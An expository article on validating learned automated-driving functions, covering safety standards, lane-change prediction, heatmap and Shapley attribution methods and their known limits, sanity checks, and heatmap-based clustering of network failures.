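# Validating Learned Driving Functions with Interpretability Methods and with Rules or Concepts Extracted from Neural Networks

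## Learned driving functions and what it means to validate them

Automated vehicles rely on learned driving functions. A driving function is a software component that does part or all of the driving task, such as detecting pedestrians, predicting what other cars will do or planning a path. It is learned when it uses a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from adjusting numerical parameters on example data instead of from written instructions. Validating a learned function means checking that it does what its intended use needs. This is hard because nobody can fully specify what the network should do, and engineers can't read its parameters the way they read program code.

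Researchers have proposed two ways around the problem. One is to explain the trained network's outputs so that an engineer can judge whether it works for the right reasons. The other is to extract concepts, rules or decision trees from the network and check those against expert knowledge or safety properties. Both matter in practice because learned functions already drive on public roads in large numbers, as the title of Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) indicates for one company.

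### A network that predicts lane changes

*Validating Machine Learning-based Highly Automated Driving Functions by Diversity* (De Candido, 2023), a doctoral dissertation from the Technical University of Munich, uses a small example in which an automated car is on a motorway and a network predicts whether a neighbouring car will change lanes. The network receives ten measurements of the neighbouring car: its velocity and acceleration, each along and across the road, and its distances to the cars ahead and behind in its own lane and in the lanes on either side. Each measurement is sampled 25 times a second for two seconds, which gives 50 values per measurement and an input table of 500 numbers.

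The output is one of seven labels. L1 marks a window that runs right up to a left lane change, L2 the two seconds before that, and L3 the two seconds before L2. R1 to R3 work the same way for changes to the right, and K means that the car keeps its lane. Written as a function, the network is

$$f: \mathbb{R}^{10\times 50} \to \{L_1, L_2, L_3, K, R_3, R_2, R_1\}.$$

The examples came from highD, a public dataset of drone recordings from six stretches of German motorway. De Candido cut the recordings into 21,854 labelled windows, kept a fifth of them for testing and trained ten network designs on the rest. Their average accuracies ranged from about 87% to 92%. No one wrote down what makes a lane change likely, and a network that relied on some peculiarity of those six stretches of road could have scored just as well.

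### Modular systems and end-to-end models

In a modular system, this predictor is one module in a chain. A perception module turns sensor data into a list of nearby objects with their positions and speeds, the prediction module estimates what those objects will do, a planning module chooses a path, and a controller steers and brakes to follow it. The modules pass each other quantities that an engineer can read, such as positions in metres and speeds in metres per second. The engineer can therefore set requirements for the lane change predictor and test it separately from the other modules.

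An end-to-end model is one network that maps sensor data directly to a planned path or control commands. Part of the network may work like a lane change predictor, but the network doesn't output that prediction, so an engineer can't test it separately. In their systematic review of 84 publications, *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024) consider end-to-end networks much less interpretable than modular systems and their errors harder to trace. Some end-to-end models also output an intermediate map of the scene, which helps a little, but the reviewers caution that such a map cannot directly explain the decision.

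Manufacturers also mix the two designs. NVIDIA runs a conventional stack beside its reasoning model Alpamayo, and an arbitration layer chooses between their proposed paths, according to a Japanese conference report, 日経ビジネス電子版 Special's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026). Such safeguards matter because the public safety evidence for end-to-end models is still mostly benchmark scores. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that formal verification of these models is far less developed than benchmarking.

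### Checking against requirements that nobody wrote

Verification means checking that a system meets its stated requirements. Validation means checking that it does what its intended use needs, which includes finding requirements and test cases that nobody had stated. The software engineer Barry Boehm summarized the difference as two questions, "Am I building the product right?" and "Am I building the right product?"

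Suppose the written requirement for the lane change predictor were 90% accuracy on unseen highD windows. Seven of De Candido's ten designs would pass, and verification against that requirement would be complete. In a separate experiment, De Candido trained networks on either highD or NGSIM, a dataset filmed from skyscrapers beside US highways, and tested them on the other. Accuracy fell by up to 70%. A manufacturer that wants to sell the car in both countries has a validation problem that checking against the original requirement would not have revealed.

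ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for vehicle electronics, is built around written requirements. Its software part covers hazards from malfunctioning behaviour and excludes nominal performance, meaning how well a system does its job when nothing is broken (ISO, 2018). In the standard's V-shaped process, engineers refine safety goals into software requirements, then an architecture, then units of code, and then test each level against the corresponding requirements. The process depends on the requirements being complete and, for much of the checking, on somebody being able to read the implementation.

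Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, worked out how much of the standard survives when one of those conditions fails. For each of its four risk grades $a$, they computed

$$S(a)=\frac{\sum_m C(m)\,R(m,a)}{\sum_m R(m,a)},$$

where $m$ runs over the verification methods (or, in a second calculation, the testing methods), $C(m)$ is 1 if the method still applies and 0 if it does not, and $R(m,a)$ is 1 for a recommended method and 2 for a highly recommended one. They then averaged over the four grades. With a readable implementation but no specification, the scores were 0.50 for verification and 0.52 for testing, so about half of the methods remained. With a specification but an unreadable implementation, testing hardly suffered (0.97), while verification fell to 0.26. Salay and Czarnecki scored the two conditions separately. A neural network that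 detects pedestrians has both problems at once, so its real position is presumably worse than either result.

Salay and Czarnecki do not think the training data can serve as the missing specification. A specification covers a potentially infinite set of inputs, whereas a training set is finite, may not be representative, and tends to contain few dangerous situations because those are rare on the road. Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, instead propose treating the test data as the requirements specification, provided that engineers fix its composition in advance. In their example, 40% of the test data comes from fine days, 30% from fine nights, 20% from rainy days and 10% from rainy nights, and each condition has its own targets. The network must recognise 90% of pedestrians and 80% of vehicles on fine days, and 85% of each on fine nights.

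This gives verification something definite to check, but it doesn't show how the network reaches its answers, for instance whether it recognises pedestrians by their bodies or by the zebra crossings they often stand on. This is worth finding out because, as Salay and Czarnecki remark, a person who could follow the logic of a pedestrian classifier could spot bad logic without any specification, since everybody is an expert on what a pedestrian is. Much of the work on interpretability for driving can be read as an attempt to let people follow that logic.

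A second standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise even when every component works as built. ISO (2022) notes that ISO 26262 assumes the intended functionality is safe, and that hazards without faults are especially relevant to machine learning. In one of its examples, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a car ahead and brakes. In another, the system cannot process an uncommon sign because the specification left it out. ISO calls this omission an insufficiency of specification and asks engineers to estimate the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios.

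That is much closer to what a learned function needs, but it is a framework for arguing about risk and gives little guidance on how to examine a network. As *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) observes, neither standard explicitly mentions deep neural networks, and the fullest guidance is in the newer ISO/PAS 8800. A third edition of ISO 26262 should adapt the software part to machine learning. UL's *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) gave 2027 as its release year.

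### Explanations to judge and objects to check

In a 2020 survey of safety assurance methods for machine learning, Gesina Schwalbe and Martin Schels divided the validation of a learned function into three parts. One is data validation, which checks whether the training and test data represent the situations the function will encounter. For example, if every recording comes from a country where people drive on the right, the network will probably fail in one where they drive on the left.

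"Qualitative" validation helps an engineer understand the model's inner representations or its reasons for an output. The usual tools are heatmaps, feature visualisation (images that show what a part of the network responds to) and text explanations. A heatmap shows attributions, which are scores for how much each part of the input contributed to the output. "Quantitative" validation covers rule extraction and concept analysis. Rule extraction derives if-then rules or a decision tree that reproduce the network's behaviour. Concept analysis matches a concept, which is a property a person can name, such as "arm" or "red light", to a pattern of activations, the numbers a layer produces for a given input.

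De Candido adopted this division for automated driving and contributed to the first two parts. The comparison of highD with NGSIM is data validation. For the qualitative part, he ran the test windows through each of the ten lane change networks and recorded the activations in the last layer before the output. One algorithm grouped these activations into clusters, and another projected them into two dimensions for an engineer to inspect. Windows labelled L1 and R1 should be far apart, since confusing an imminent move to the left with one to the right is dangerous. De Candido argues that ten designs with similar accuracy can differ considerably in how well they separate these windows, so accuracy alone is a poor basis for choosing one. The dissertation also includes a lane change detector that is interpretable by design.

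He left the quantitative methods aside, noting that, to his knowledge, nobody had explicitly used them in automated driving. There were, however, a few examples. Kuznietsov and colleagues searched the literature in September 2023, the same year the university accepted the dissertation, and found a lane change predictor that relied on rule extraction and a decision tree trained to imitate a learned driving policy.

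The two terms are also somewhat misleading, because which one a method gets has little to do with whether it produces numbers. De Candido scored his clusters with the adjusted Rand index, which measures how well they matched the true labels, and still called the method qualitative. Heatmaps can also be measured. One traffic sign monitor in the review by Kuznietsov and colleagues computes a heatmap at runtime and measures its Euclidean distance from a stored heatmap for each type of sign.

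A heatmap for the lane change predictor might show that sideways velocity in the last half second contributed most to an L1 output. Somebody then has to judge whether that is a good reason. Rule extraction might instead produce a rule such as "if the car drifts left faster than 0.4 m/s and the gap behind it in the left lane exceeds 30 m, predict L1" (the numbers are invented). A program can run this rule on every recorded window, and a solver can search for inputs, including unrecorded ones, on which the rule gives a dangerous answer. An expert can also object to the 30 m threshold. However, all these checks test the rule rather than the network that the car runs.

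Concept analysis fits the division less neatly. An engineer can check the activation pattern for "arm" by counting how often it appears when there is an arm in the picture, but whether a pedestrian detector should depend on arms is a matter of judgement.

### What an explanation has to get right

Kuznietsov and colleagues sort the same literature differently, by the role that explainable AI plays in a driving system:

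- Interpretable design: the function itself is simple or structured enough to understand.
- Interpretable surrogate models: a readable model approximates an opaque one.
- Interpretable monitoring: a readable model checks the opaque one's outputs while the car drives.
- Auxiliary explanations: the function supplies extra information about its output, such as a heatmap or a written reason.
- Interpretable validation: a readable algorithm generates hostile behaviour by other road users in order to test the vehicle.

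The last of these categories is much narrower than validation in the ordinary sense, and only five of the reviewed works belong to it. Heatmaps and written reasons mostly count as auxiliary explanations, while extracted rules can serve as surrogate models or monitors. The reviewers judge that auxiliary explanations usually reveal too little about the decision process to improve safety, and that surrogate models cannot give formal guarantees.

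Behind these doubts are a few terms that are easy to run together. A post-hoc interpretability method explains a network after training without changing it; computing a heatmap for a finished lane change predictor is an example. A surrogate is the simpler model that stands in for the network, say a decision tree that an engineer has fitted to the predictor's own outputs. Fidelity is how often the surrogate gives the same output as the network on a stated set of inputs. For a network $f$, a surrogate $g$ and a set of inputs $D$,

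$$\text{fidelity}(g, f; D) = \frac{|\{x \in D : g(x) = f(x)\}|}{|D|}.$$

A tree that agrees with the predictor on 950 of 1,000 highD windows has a fidelity of 95% on those windows. Its fidelity on American traffic would have to be measured separately. Fidelity also differs from accuracy, because a surrogate's fidelity rises when it copies the network's mistakes.

An explanation is faithful if it names what actually caused the output. Suppose the predictor reacts to sideways acceleration while the tree splits on sideways velocity. If the two usually occur together in the recordings, the tree can reach high fidelity and still give the wrong reason. For a car drifting left at a steady sideways speed, the tree would predict a lane change and the predictor would not. An engineer can look for such cases with a counterfactual, an input changed in one respect to see whether the output changes. Here,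 the engineer would raise the sideways velocity, leave the acceleration at zero and check which label the predictor gives.

A person looking at an explanation cannot see directly whether it is faithful. Kuznietsov and colleagues raise this problem for attention weights, the scores some networks assign to parts of their input, which developers often display as heatmaps. A heatmap can be plausible, matching what a human driver would look at, and still be wrong about what caused the network's output. That error can lead people to rely on the system too much or too little.

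## Heatmaps and feature attribution

Each heatmap, which many researchers call a saliency map, attributes one number from the network's output to the parts of one input. For a steering network, that number might be the steering angle, and each pixel of the camera image gets a score. Engineers began to draw such maps for modern driving networks around 2016 to find out whether a network steered by the lane markings or by something that often appeared alongside them. The way a method computes its scores largely determines what a heatmap can be used as evidence for.

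### How attribution methods compute their scores

The simplest score is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly. For a network $f$ and an input $x$, pixel $j$ receives $\partial f/\partial x_j$, and a single backward pass computes the scores of all pixels. However, the gradient can be zero even for an input that strongly affects the output. Suppose a lane change score rises with a neighbouring car's sideways velocity up to 0.3 m/s and then stays flat. For a car drifting at 0.5 m/s, the gradient with respect to that velocity is zero, although the drift is the whole reason for the output.

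Integrated Gradients deals with this by adding up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline input $\bar{x}$, such as a black image, to the real one:

$$\phi_j=(x_j-\bar{x}_j)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f(\bar{x}+\alpha(x-\bar{x}))}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha.$$

With a baseline velocity of zero, the integral includes the rise below 0.3 m/s, so the drift gets its full score. In general, the scores add up to $f(x)-f(\bar{x})$, a property called completeness. Other variants change the gradient to get cleaner heatmaps. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. Guided backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero during the backward pass. Grad-CAM uses the gradients at the last convolutional layer (convolutional layers slide small filters over the image), which gives a coarser map.

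Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues published in 2015, starts from the output value, treats it as the total relevance, and distributes it backwards layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. If neuron $j$ has activation $a_j$ and feeds neuron $k$ in the next layer with weight $w_{jk}$, then

$$R_j=\sum_k\frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\epsilon_k+\sum_i a_i w_{ik}}\,R_k,$$

where $i$ runs over all neurons that feed $k$, and $\epsilon_k$ is a small number with the same sign as the sum beside it, which prevents division by zero. If a neuron with relevance 8 received 3 from one input and 1 from another, it passes back 6 and 2. The total stays the same from layer to layer, apart from what $\epsilon_k$ and the network's bias terms absorb.

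Perturbation methods need no access to the inside of the network. RISE, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced in 2018, covers the image with $N$ random masks $M_i$, runs the network on every masked copy and scores pixel $p$ by the average output over the copies that left it visible:

$$S(p)=\frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x\odot M_i)\,M_i(p).$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies the image and mask pixel by pixel, and $\mathbb{E}[M]$ is the average share of the image left visible. One heatmap takes thousands of runs of the network, and the masked copies look unlike anything in the training data.

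Attention weights are already part of some networks. Such a network computes a number $s_i$ for each region of the image, turns these numbers into weights that sum to one,

$$\alpha_i=\frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_j\exp(s_j)},$$

and multiplies each region's features by its weight before passing them on. Displaying the weights costs almost nothing. They measure how strongly each region entered the next layer, though, and the later layers may make little use of it.

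Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide the winnings of a team among its players. In attribution the players are the inputs. Let $v(S)$ be the result that the network achieves when it has only the inputs in the set $S$. With $n$ inputs in the full set $N$, input $i$ receives

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr),$$

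which is its average contribution over every order in which the inputs could join.

Take a network that predicts where a car will be in three seconds, with two neighbouring cars A and B (the numbers are invented). Without either neighbour the prediction is 2.0 m off. With A alone it is 1.0 m off, with B alone 2.2 m, and with both 1.1 m. Let $v$ be the reduction in error, so that $v(\emptyset)=0$, $v(A)=1.0$, $v(B)=-0.2$ and $v(AB)=0.9$. Car A contributes 1.0 if it joins first and $0.9-(-0.2)=1.1$ if it joins second. Car B contributes $-0.2$ or $0.9-1.0=-0.1$. Hence

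$$\phi_A=\tfrac12(1.0+1.1)=1.05,\qquad \phi_B=\tfrac12(-0.2-0.1)=-0.15.$$

The two values add up to the total improvement of 0.9 m. A improves the prediction, while B slightly worsens it. The number of sets doubles with each additional neighbouring car and exceeds a million with 20, so researchers usually sample some of the orders instead of computing them all.

### Shifting and masking what a steering network uses

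PilotNet, an end-to-end model from NVIDIA, turned front-camera images into steering commands. It learned from recordings of human drivers, and engineers did not explicitly train it to recognize lane markings. To see what such networks relied on, Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016) developed VisualBackProp, a heatmap method fast enough to run while the car drives.

VisualBackProp first averages the feature maps, the grids of activations that a convolutional layer produces, within each layer. Then it enlarges the averaged map of the deepest layer to the size of the one before it, multiplies the two point by point, and repeats this until it reaches the image. A pixel in the resulting mask is bright only if the activations around its position are high in every layer. Computing a mask took 2.0 ms on average, against 24.6 ms for LRP, and the two methods gave similar pictures. On road videos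 from Udacity, the masks settled on lane markings as training went on, while horizontal lines across the road stayed dark. In images from sharp turns, where one steering error exceeded 20 degrees, Bojarski and colleagues linked a large error to a poor visual cue. A debugging tool should reveal such links, although a handful of images can't establish how often they occur.

VisualBackProp is fast because it leaves out parts of the network's computation. In the exact formula that the same paper derives, a pixel's contribution depends on the connection weights along every path from the pixel to the last convolutional layer. VisualBackProp uses only the activations along those paths, an approximation that its developers defend for small filters. It also ignores everything after the last convolutional layer. *Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset* (2021) gives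 this as a reason to doubt that the mask marks what contributed to the output. PilotNet has three further layers that turn the features into a steering command, and replacing their weights with random numbers would make the steering random without changing the heatmap for a given image.

A separate experiment therefore had to show that the bright regions affected steering. Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers*, split each image into a salient part and a background. The salient part contained all pixels where the mask exceeded a threshold, plus a 30-pixel margin around them, and the background contained the rest. They moved one part sideways, kept the other in place, fed the edited image to PilotNet and measured the median change in steering over 200 images. Moving the salient part changed the steering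 almost as much as moving the whole image, and the change grew linearly with the distance. Moving the background had a much smaller effect.

This is good evidence that the masks contained most of what PilotNet used to steer, but weaker evidence that they contained little else. The paper does not report how much of the image the enlarged salient regions covered. It also has no control that moves a region of equal size chosen by a cruder rule, such as selecting everything with a sharp edge. A median can also hide individual images in which the background did control the steering, which are the images a safety engineer would most like to find.

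Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, tested the heatmap region by region. Their steering network divided each image into a 10 by 20 grid and computed an attention weight for each region. They trained it on three datasets with about 16 hours of driving. Attention caused little or no loss of accuracy. On the Comma.ai data, the average steering error was 2.44 degrees for the best attention network and 2.54 for a comparable network without attention. On Udacity, the errors were 4.15 and 4.12 degrees, respectively.

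For each attention map, Kim and Canny scattered 500 points over the image, more densely where attention was high, and grouped them into blobs with a clustering algorithm. They then blacked out one blob at a time and measured whether the prediction got worse. Of the blobs, 62% had no real effect on the Comma.ai data, and 58% had none on a dataset from a Hyundai research centre. They called these blobs spurious because the network gave them weight but they did not affect the steering, so an engineer looking at the raw map would have wrongly thought they mattered.

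Blacking out one blob at a time can miss redundant features. If a network can follow either the left or the right lane marking, removing only one doesn't change its output, so both look spurious. Shapley values avoid this because they average a feature's effect over all combinations of the other features, including those in which the other marking is already removed.

### Do trajectory predictors use the other cars?

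Trajectory predictors estimate the path of one road user, the target, from its past movement and the movements of its neighbours. Around 2020, developers credited much of the progress in these predictors to better modelling of interactions. Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *You Mostly Walk Alone*, checked this by using Shapley values to divide the prediction error among the target's past path and each neighbour. They removed a neighbour by cutting its connection to the target inside the network, so the network behaved as if that neighbour were absent. They took the Shapley value of the most helpful neighbour in each scene and averaged these values over the dataset. As a control, they inserted a random road user from another time or scene.

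On nuScenes, a driving dataset from Boston and Singapore, and on two datasets that consist mostly of pedestrians, the most helpful neighbour contributed almost nothing to the prediction, and a random agent added to the scene contributed about as much as a real neighbour. Removing all neighbours left the average error of Trajectron++, a leading predictor at the time, unchanged at 0.49 on nuScenes, but removing them from recordings of basketball games raised its error from 4.86 to 6.62. The networks could learn interactions from data that contained enough of them, which the usual benchmarks apparently did not.

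An accuracy score would not have revealed this, because a predictor that extends each car's past movement can do well on a benchmark and still fail when somebody brakes to let another car merge. Makansi and colleagues caution that an attribution value near zero does not prove that the neighbour had no influence on the target in reality, because the network may have failed to learn that influence.

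Newer predictors do respond to neighbouring road users, but this does not always improve their predictions. In *Super Agents and Confounders*, Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026) computed a Shapley value for every neighbour in five recent predictors. The table gives the average prediction error for two of them with all neighbours, with none, and with only the neighbours that had reduced the error.

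| Predictor and dataset | All neighbours | None | Only helpful ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet, nuScenes | 1.053 | 1.116 | 0.961 |
| MTR, Waymo Open Motion | 0.700 | 0.893 | 0.695 |

MTR's error rises by more than a quarter without neighbours, so the model does use them. QEANet gains much less from neighbours because the harmful ones cancel most of the benefit of the helpful ones. The last column overstates the benefit of filtering. Identifying the helpful neighbours requires knowing the target's true future path, and removing the neighbours that increased the error in a given scene will lower it even when they did so by chance.

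More worryingly, the attributions changed when the network was retrained. Jost and colleagues trained QEANet five times on the same data with different random starting values and counted how many of the five networks each neighbour helped. The networks agreed about as often as coin tosses would, although repeated runs on a single trained network agreed well. The values therefore describe something real about a particular network, but an engineer who has confirmed that a predictor uses the braking car ahead must check again after every retraining, even if the accuracy has not changed.

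### Heatmaps of networks that have learned nothing

A heatmap that explains a particular network should change if the network loses what it has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first test, they replaced the learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the new heatmaps with the original. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a fresh network until it had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. Such a network has learned nothing about what the images show, so it does no better than guessing on new images.

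Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. The maps from guided backpropagation, and from a combination of it with Grad-CAM, hardly changed when the weights were randomized. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks outlines without a trained network. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. After the top layers were randomized, the signs of its scores no longer matched those in the original map, but a person could still make out the bird from the photograph. Driving images are full of strong outlines, including lane markings, kerbs and cars, so a map that mostly traces edges will look sensible to anyone who hopes the network uses the relevant parts of the scene.

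In one of the two main replies, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that the choice of images caused some of the failures. When a picture contains a single digit on a black background, both a trained and a random network have little else to respond to, so similar maps don't reflect a flaw in the method. They built tasks with two objects in each image, such as an espresso beside a baboon, where only the espresso determined the label. In that example, guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the random one.

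In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object to using the test to rank heatmap methods. A heatmap of pure noise gets an excellent score because it never resembles the heatmap made before randomisation. Randomising only the top layers also leaves the lower layers intact, so anything the lower layers do not respond to should stay dark in both heatmaps. In their own test, which covered parts of the image and measured how well the heatmap predicted the change in output, guided backpropagation and LRP did clearly better than plain gradients.

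Neither reply refutes the basic requirement that a map must depend on the network, and Yona and Greenfeld explicitly agree that a map is useless for debugging the network otherwise. They worry that the requirement is too weak, since nearly every method may meet it on a suitable task. For driving, the tests seem best used as a minimum check on the engineer's own network and images. The objection about images of single digits applies less to road scenes, which contain many objects. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) adapts both tests to detectors, the kind of network that finds pedestrians and vehicles. VisualBackProp would fail part of the first test because nothing after the last convolutional layer can alter its mask.

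### The impossibility theorems

A second, mathematical objection is that completeness can require the same attribution for two networks that differ in their sensitivity to sensor error. In the earlier example, the car drifts sideways at 0.5 m/s and the baseline is zero. One network's lane change score might rise from 0 to 1 by 0.3 m/s and then stay there, while another's stays at 0 until 0.4 m/s and then climbs steeply, reaching 1 at 0.5 m/s and 2 at 0.6 m/s. At 0.5 m/s, both scores are 1 above their baseline value, so completeness requires the same attribution for both. But if the sensor misreads the velocity by 0.05 m/s, the first network's score stays the same and the second's changes by 0.5.

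*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem persists with any number of inputs for every method that is both complete and linear. A method is linear if it gives each input the score it would have received alone whenever the network is a sum of separate functions, one for each input. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, the most widely used Shapley method, satisfy both conditions.

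The theorem imagines a user who wants to decide between two possible behaviours near a given input, for instance "the output reacts to this pixel" and "it does not", and who sees only the attributions. Let sensitivity be the probability that the user detects a reaction that exists, and specificity the probability that the user correctly reports none, each for the least favourable network. Then

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity},$$

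which is what the user could achieve by tossing a coin. The proof needs a class of networks rich enough to include piecewise linear functions, which ordinary neural networks easily satisfy, and a baseline that lies outside the neighbourhood in question.

The proof describes a worst case, and training might never produce the awkward networks it uses, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They used the attributions to predict whether small changes to an input would matter and whether raising an input would raise the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients did much better on some of the five tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on the three image datasets. These networks were small and the tests concerned single pixels, whereas an engineer looks at whole objects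 in a driving heatmap. Looking at whole objects may help in practice, but it does not remove the problem, because the proof also extends to groups of inputs.

Two further results concern correlated inputs, such as sideways velocity and sideways acceleration. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that when two correlated inputs matter equally, the order in which SHAP ranks them flips about half the time, which resembles the pattern in the retrained predictors of Jost and colleagues. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single inputs fail even on very simple functions of correlated inputs, and proposes scoring groups of inputs instead. This requires building the network around those groups, so it does not help with an existing network.

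Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking the network directly. To learn whether an output depends on a certain input, vary that input many times and watch the output. Suppose that the output can change by at most $L$ for each unit of change in the input, that the input may vary by $\delta$, and that a change of $\varepsilon$ or more would matter. Then $n$ random trials never raise a false alarm, and they detect a real dependence with probability at least

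$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}.$$

For $L=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, five trials on one input give a probability of 92%. The number of trials grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so ten inputs together need about 20,000. Varying all the pixels of a camera image is therefore infeasible, and someone first has to choose a few meaningful features to vary.

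In this light, the driving experiments look like stronger evidence than the heatmaps that accompanied them. NVIDIA's engineers moved the salient regions, and Kim and Canny blacked out their blobs. Both teams tested the network directly and used the heatmap only to choose where to intervene. The theorem is also less of a problem for the Shapley analyses of trajectory predictors. Makansi and colleagues wanted to know how much a neighbour's presence reduced the error, and their method averages that quantity. The theorem becomes a problem when someone reads the resulting value as a prediction of what happens if the neighbour moves half a metre.

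### What a heatmap leaves out

Even a faithful heatmap shows only where the relevant information was in the image, not how the network interpreted it. The pixels of a red traffic light can be highlighted whether the network classified the light as red or as green. Similarly, a highlighted pedestrian at the kerb may have been classified as about to cross, as waiting, or even as a post. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) remarks about Kim and Canny's maps that a developer of the steering system may need more than a heatmap.

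Current end-to-end models widen the gap because they plan a whole path from several cameras, so an engineer must first decide which single number to attribute. *Can Attribution Predict Planning Errors?* (2026) uses the straight-line distance between planned paths and searches all six camera views of a nuScenes scene together. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) argues that saliency maps bring out only the most prominent of the several factors that usually influence a driving decision. If a car slows down for both a cyclist and a bend, a map that shows only the cyclist is correct but explains the decision poorly.

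Tests on such models are still limited. *TuringPAI* (2026) applies Integrated Gradients to two versions of a vision-language-action model, a network that combines images and language to produce driving actions, and notes that researchers have explored attribution less for this kind of model. In a daytime left turn, the maps for both versions highlighted the car ahead, a cyclist and a pedestrian near the crossing. One version's maps were more concentrated, with less brightness on sky and buildings. The comparison is by eye, and Integrated Gradients maps still showed the bird after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised the network. A third map, from a randomised copy of the model, would show how much of the agreement comes from the street scene itself.

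Other recent work uses heatmaps for more limited purposes. *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering* (2025) compares heatmaps from a steering network adapted to Australian highways in different ways, to see whether mirroring the training images first helps the network use the correct side of the road. *Can Attribution Predict Planning Errors?* tests whether heatmaps from three end-to-end planners can be used to warn of risky plans. This question has an advantage over asking whether a heatmap looks reasonable, because researchers can answer it with recorded drives by checking whether the warnings precede bad plans more often than good ones. Researchers have also used large sets of heatmaps to sort a network's failures into groups.

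### Reading a plausible or an implausible heatmap

When a pedestrian detector reports a person and the heatmap highlights that person, a safety engineer can conclude very little from the heatmap alone, since an edge detector could produce a similar picture. The engineer can check whether randomising the network's weights changes the heatmap, and whether covering or moving the person changes the output more than the same edit to a background patch of equal size. If both hold, the engineer may conclude that the highlighted region influenced the output. For that image, this rules out a detection based entirely on the surroundings.

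Repeating the checks on many images supports a broader, statistical claim. If none of 200 randomly chosen images shows reliance on the background, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5% at the 95% confidence level. This limit applies only to the kind of roads in the sample, and it does not cover reactions to small changes in the person's position or clothing, which would need separate trials.

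If the heatmap highlights the zebra crossing instead, there are at least three possible reasons. The detector may infer pedestrians from crossings, which would be dangerous wherever people cross elsewhere. The heatmap may be wrong, as most of Kim and Canny's raw attention blobs were. Or the cue may be legitimate but unexpected. For example, PilotNet's masks marked bushes along the edge of the road, which its developers had not thought of but which are reasonable to steer by where there are no painted lines.

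The engineer can distinguish these cases by editing the image. If the detector still finds the person after the crossing is removed, and reports nobody on an empty crossing, the heatmap was probably misleading. If the detector misses the person, or reports one on the empty crossing, the fault is real even if the heatmap is unreliable, and the engineer can add the edited image to the test set for the next version of the network.

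## Grouping failures by their heatmaps

Editing an image can show why a network failed on it, but a test set may contain thousands of failures. One network that estimates where a driver is looking got 5,371 of its 132,630 test images wrong. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020) proposes grouping failures with similar heatmaps, so that an engineer can look at only a few images from each group. The method, HUDD, assumes that images on which a network fails for the same reason produce similar heatmaps. Each group may correspond to one of the hazardous scenarios that engineers should consider under ISO 21448.

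### How HUDD forms the groups

HUDD first runs the network on a labelled test set and keeps the images the network gets wrong. For each image, it then uses layer-wise relevance propagation to compute a heatmap for every internal layer, with one score per neuron. Fahmy and colleagues prefer internal layers because these filter out details such as the background. The heatmaps are large, with 169 × 256 entries for the eighth layer of AlexNet, the image classifier whose design five of the six tested networks follow.

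Next, HUDD rescales the entries of each layer to lie between 0 and 1 and measures how far apart two failing images $a$ and $b$ are at layer $L$:

$$d_L(a,b)=\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\bigl(\tilde H^L_a[i,j]-\tilde H^L_b[i,j]\bigr)^2},$$

where $\tilde H^L_a$ is the rescaled heatmap of image $a$. A hierarchical clustering algorithm then groups the images. Each image starts as a cluster of its own, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds the least variance. To choose the number of clusters, HUDD looks for the point after which further clusters hardly reduce the score

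$$\text{WICD}(L)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{|C_j|}{n}\,\text{ICD}(C_j).$$

Here $k$ is the number of clusters, $n$ is the number of failing images, and $\text{ICD}(C_j)$ is the average distance between two images in cluster $C_j$. HUDD computes this score for every layer and keeps the layer with the lowest one.

An engineer then looks at a few images from each cluster and names what they have in common. For the gaze network, one cluster contained eyes with barely visible pupils, and another contained gaze angles close to the border between two of the eight labels. In a third, the eyes looked straight at the centre, a direction the network had no label for. This missing label is an insufficiency of specification in the sense of ISO 21448.

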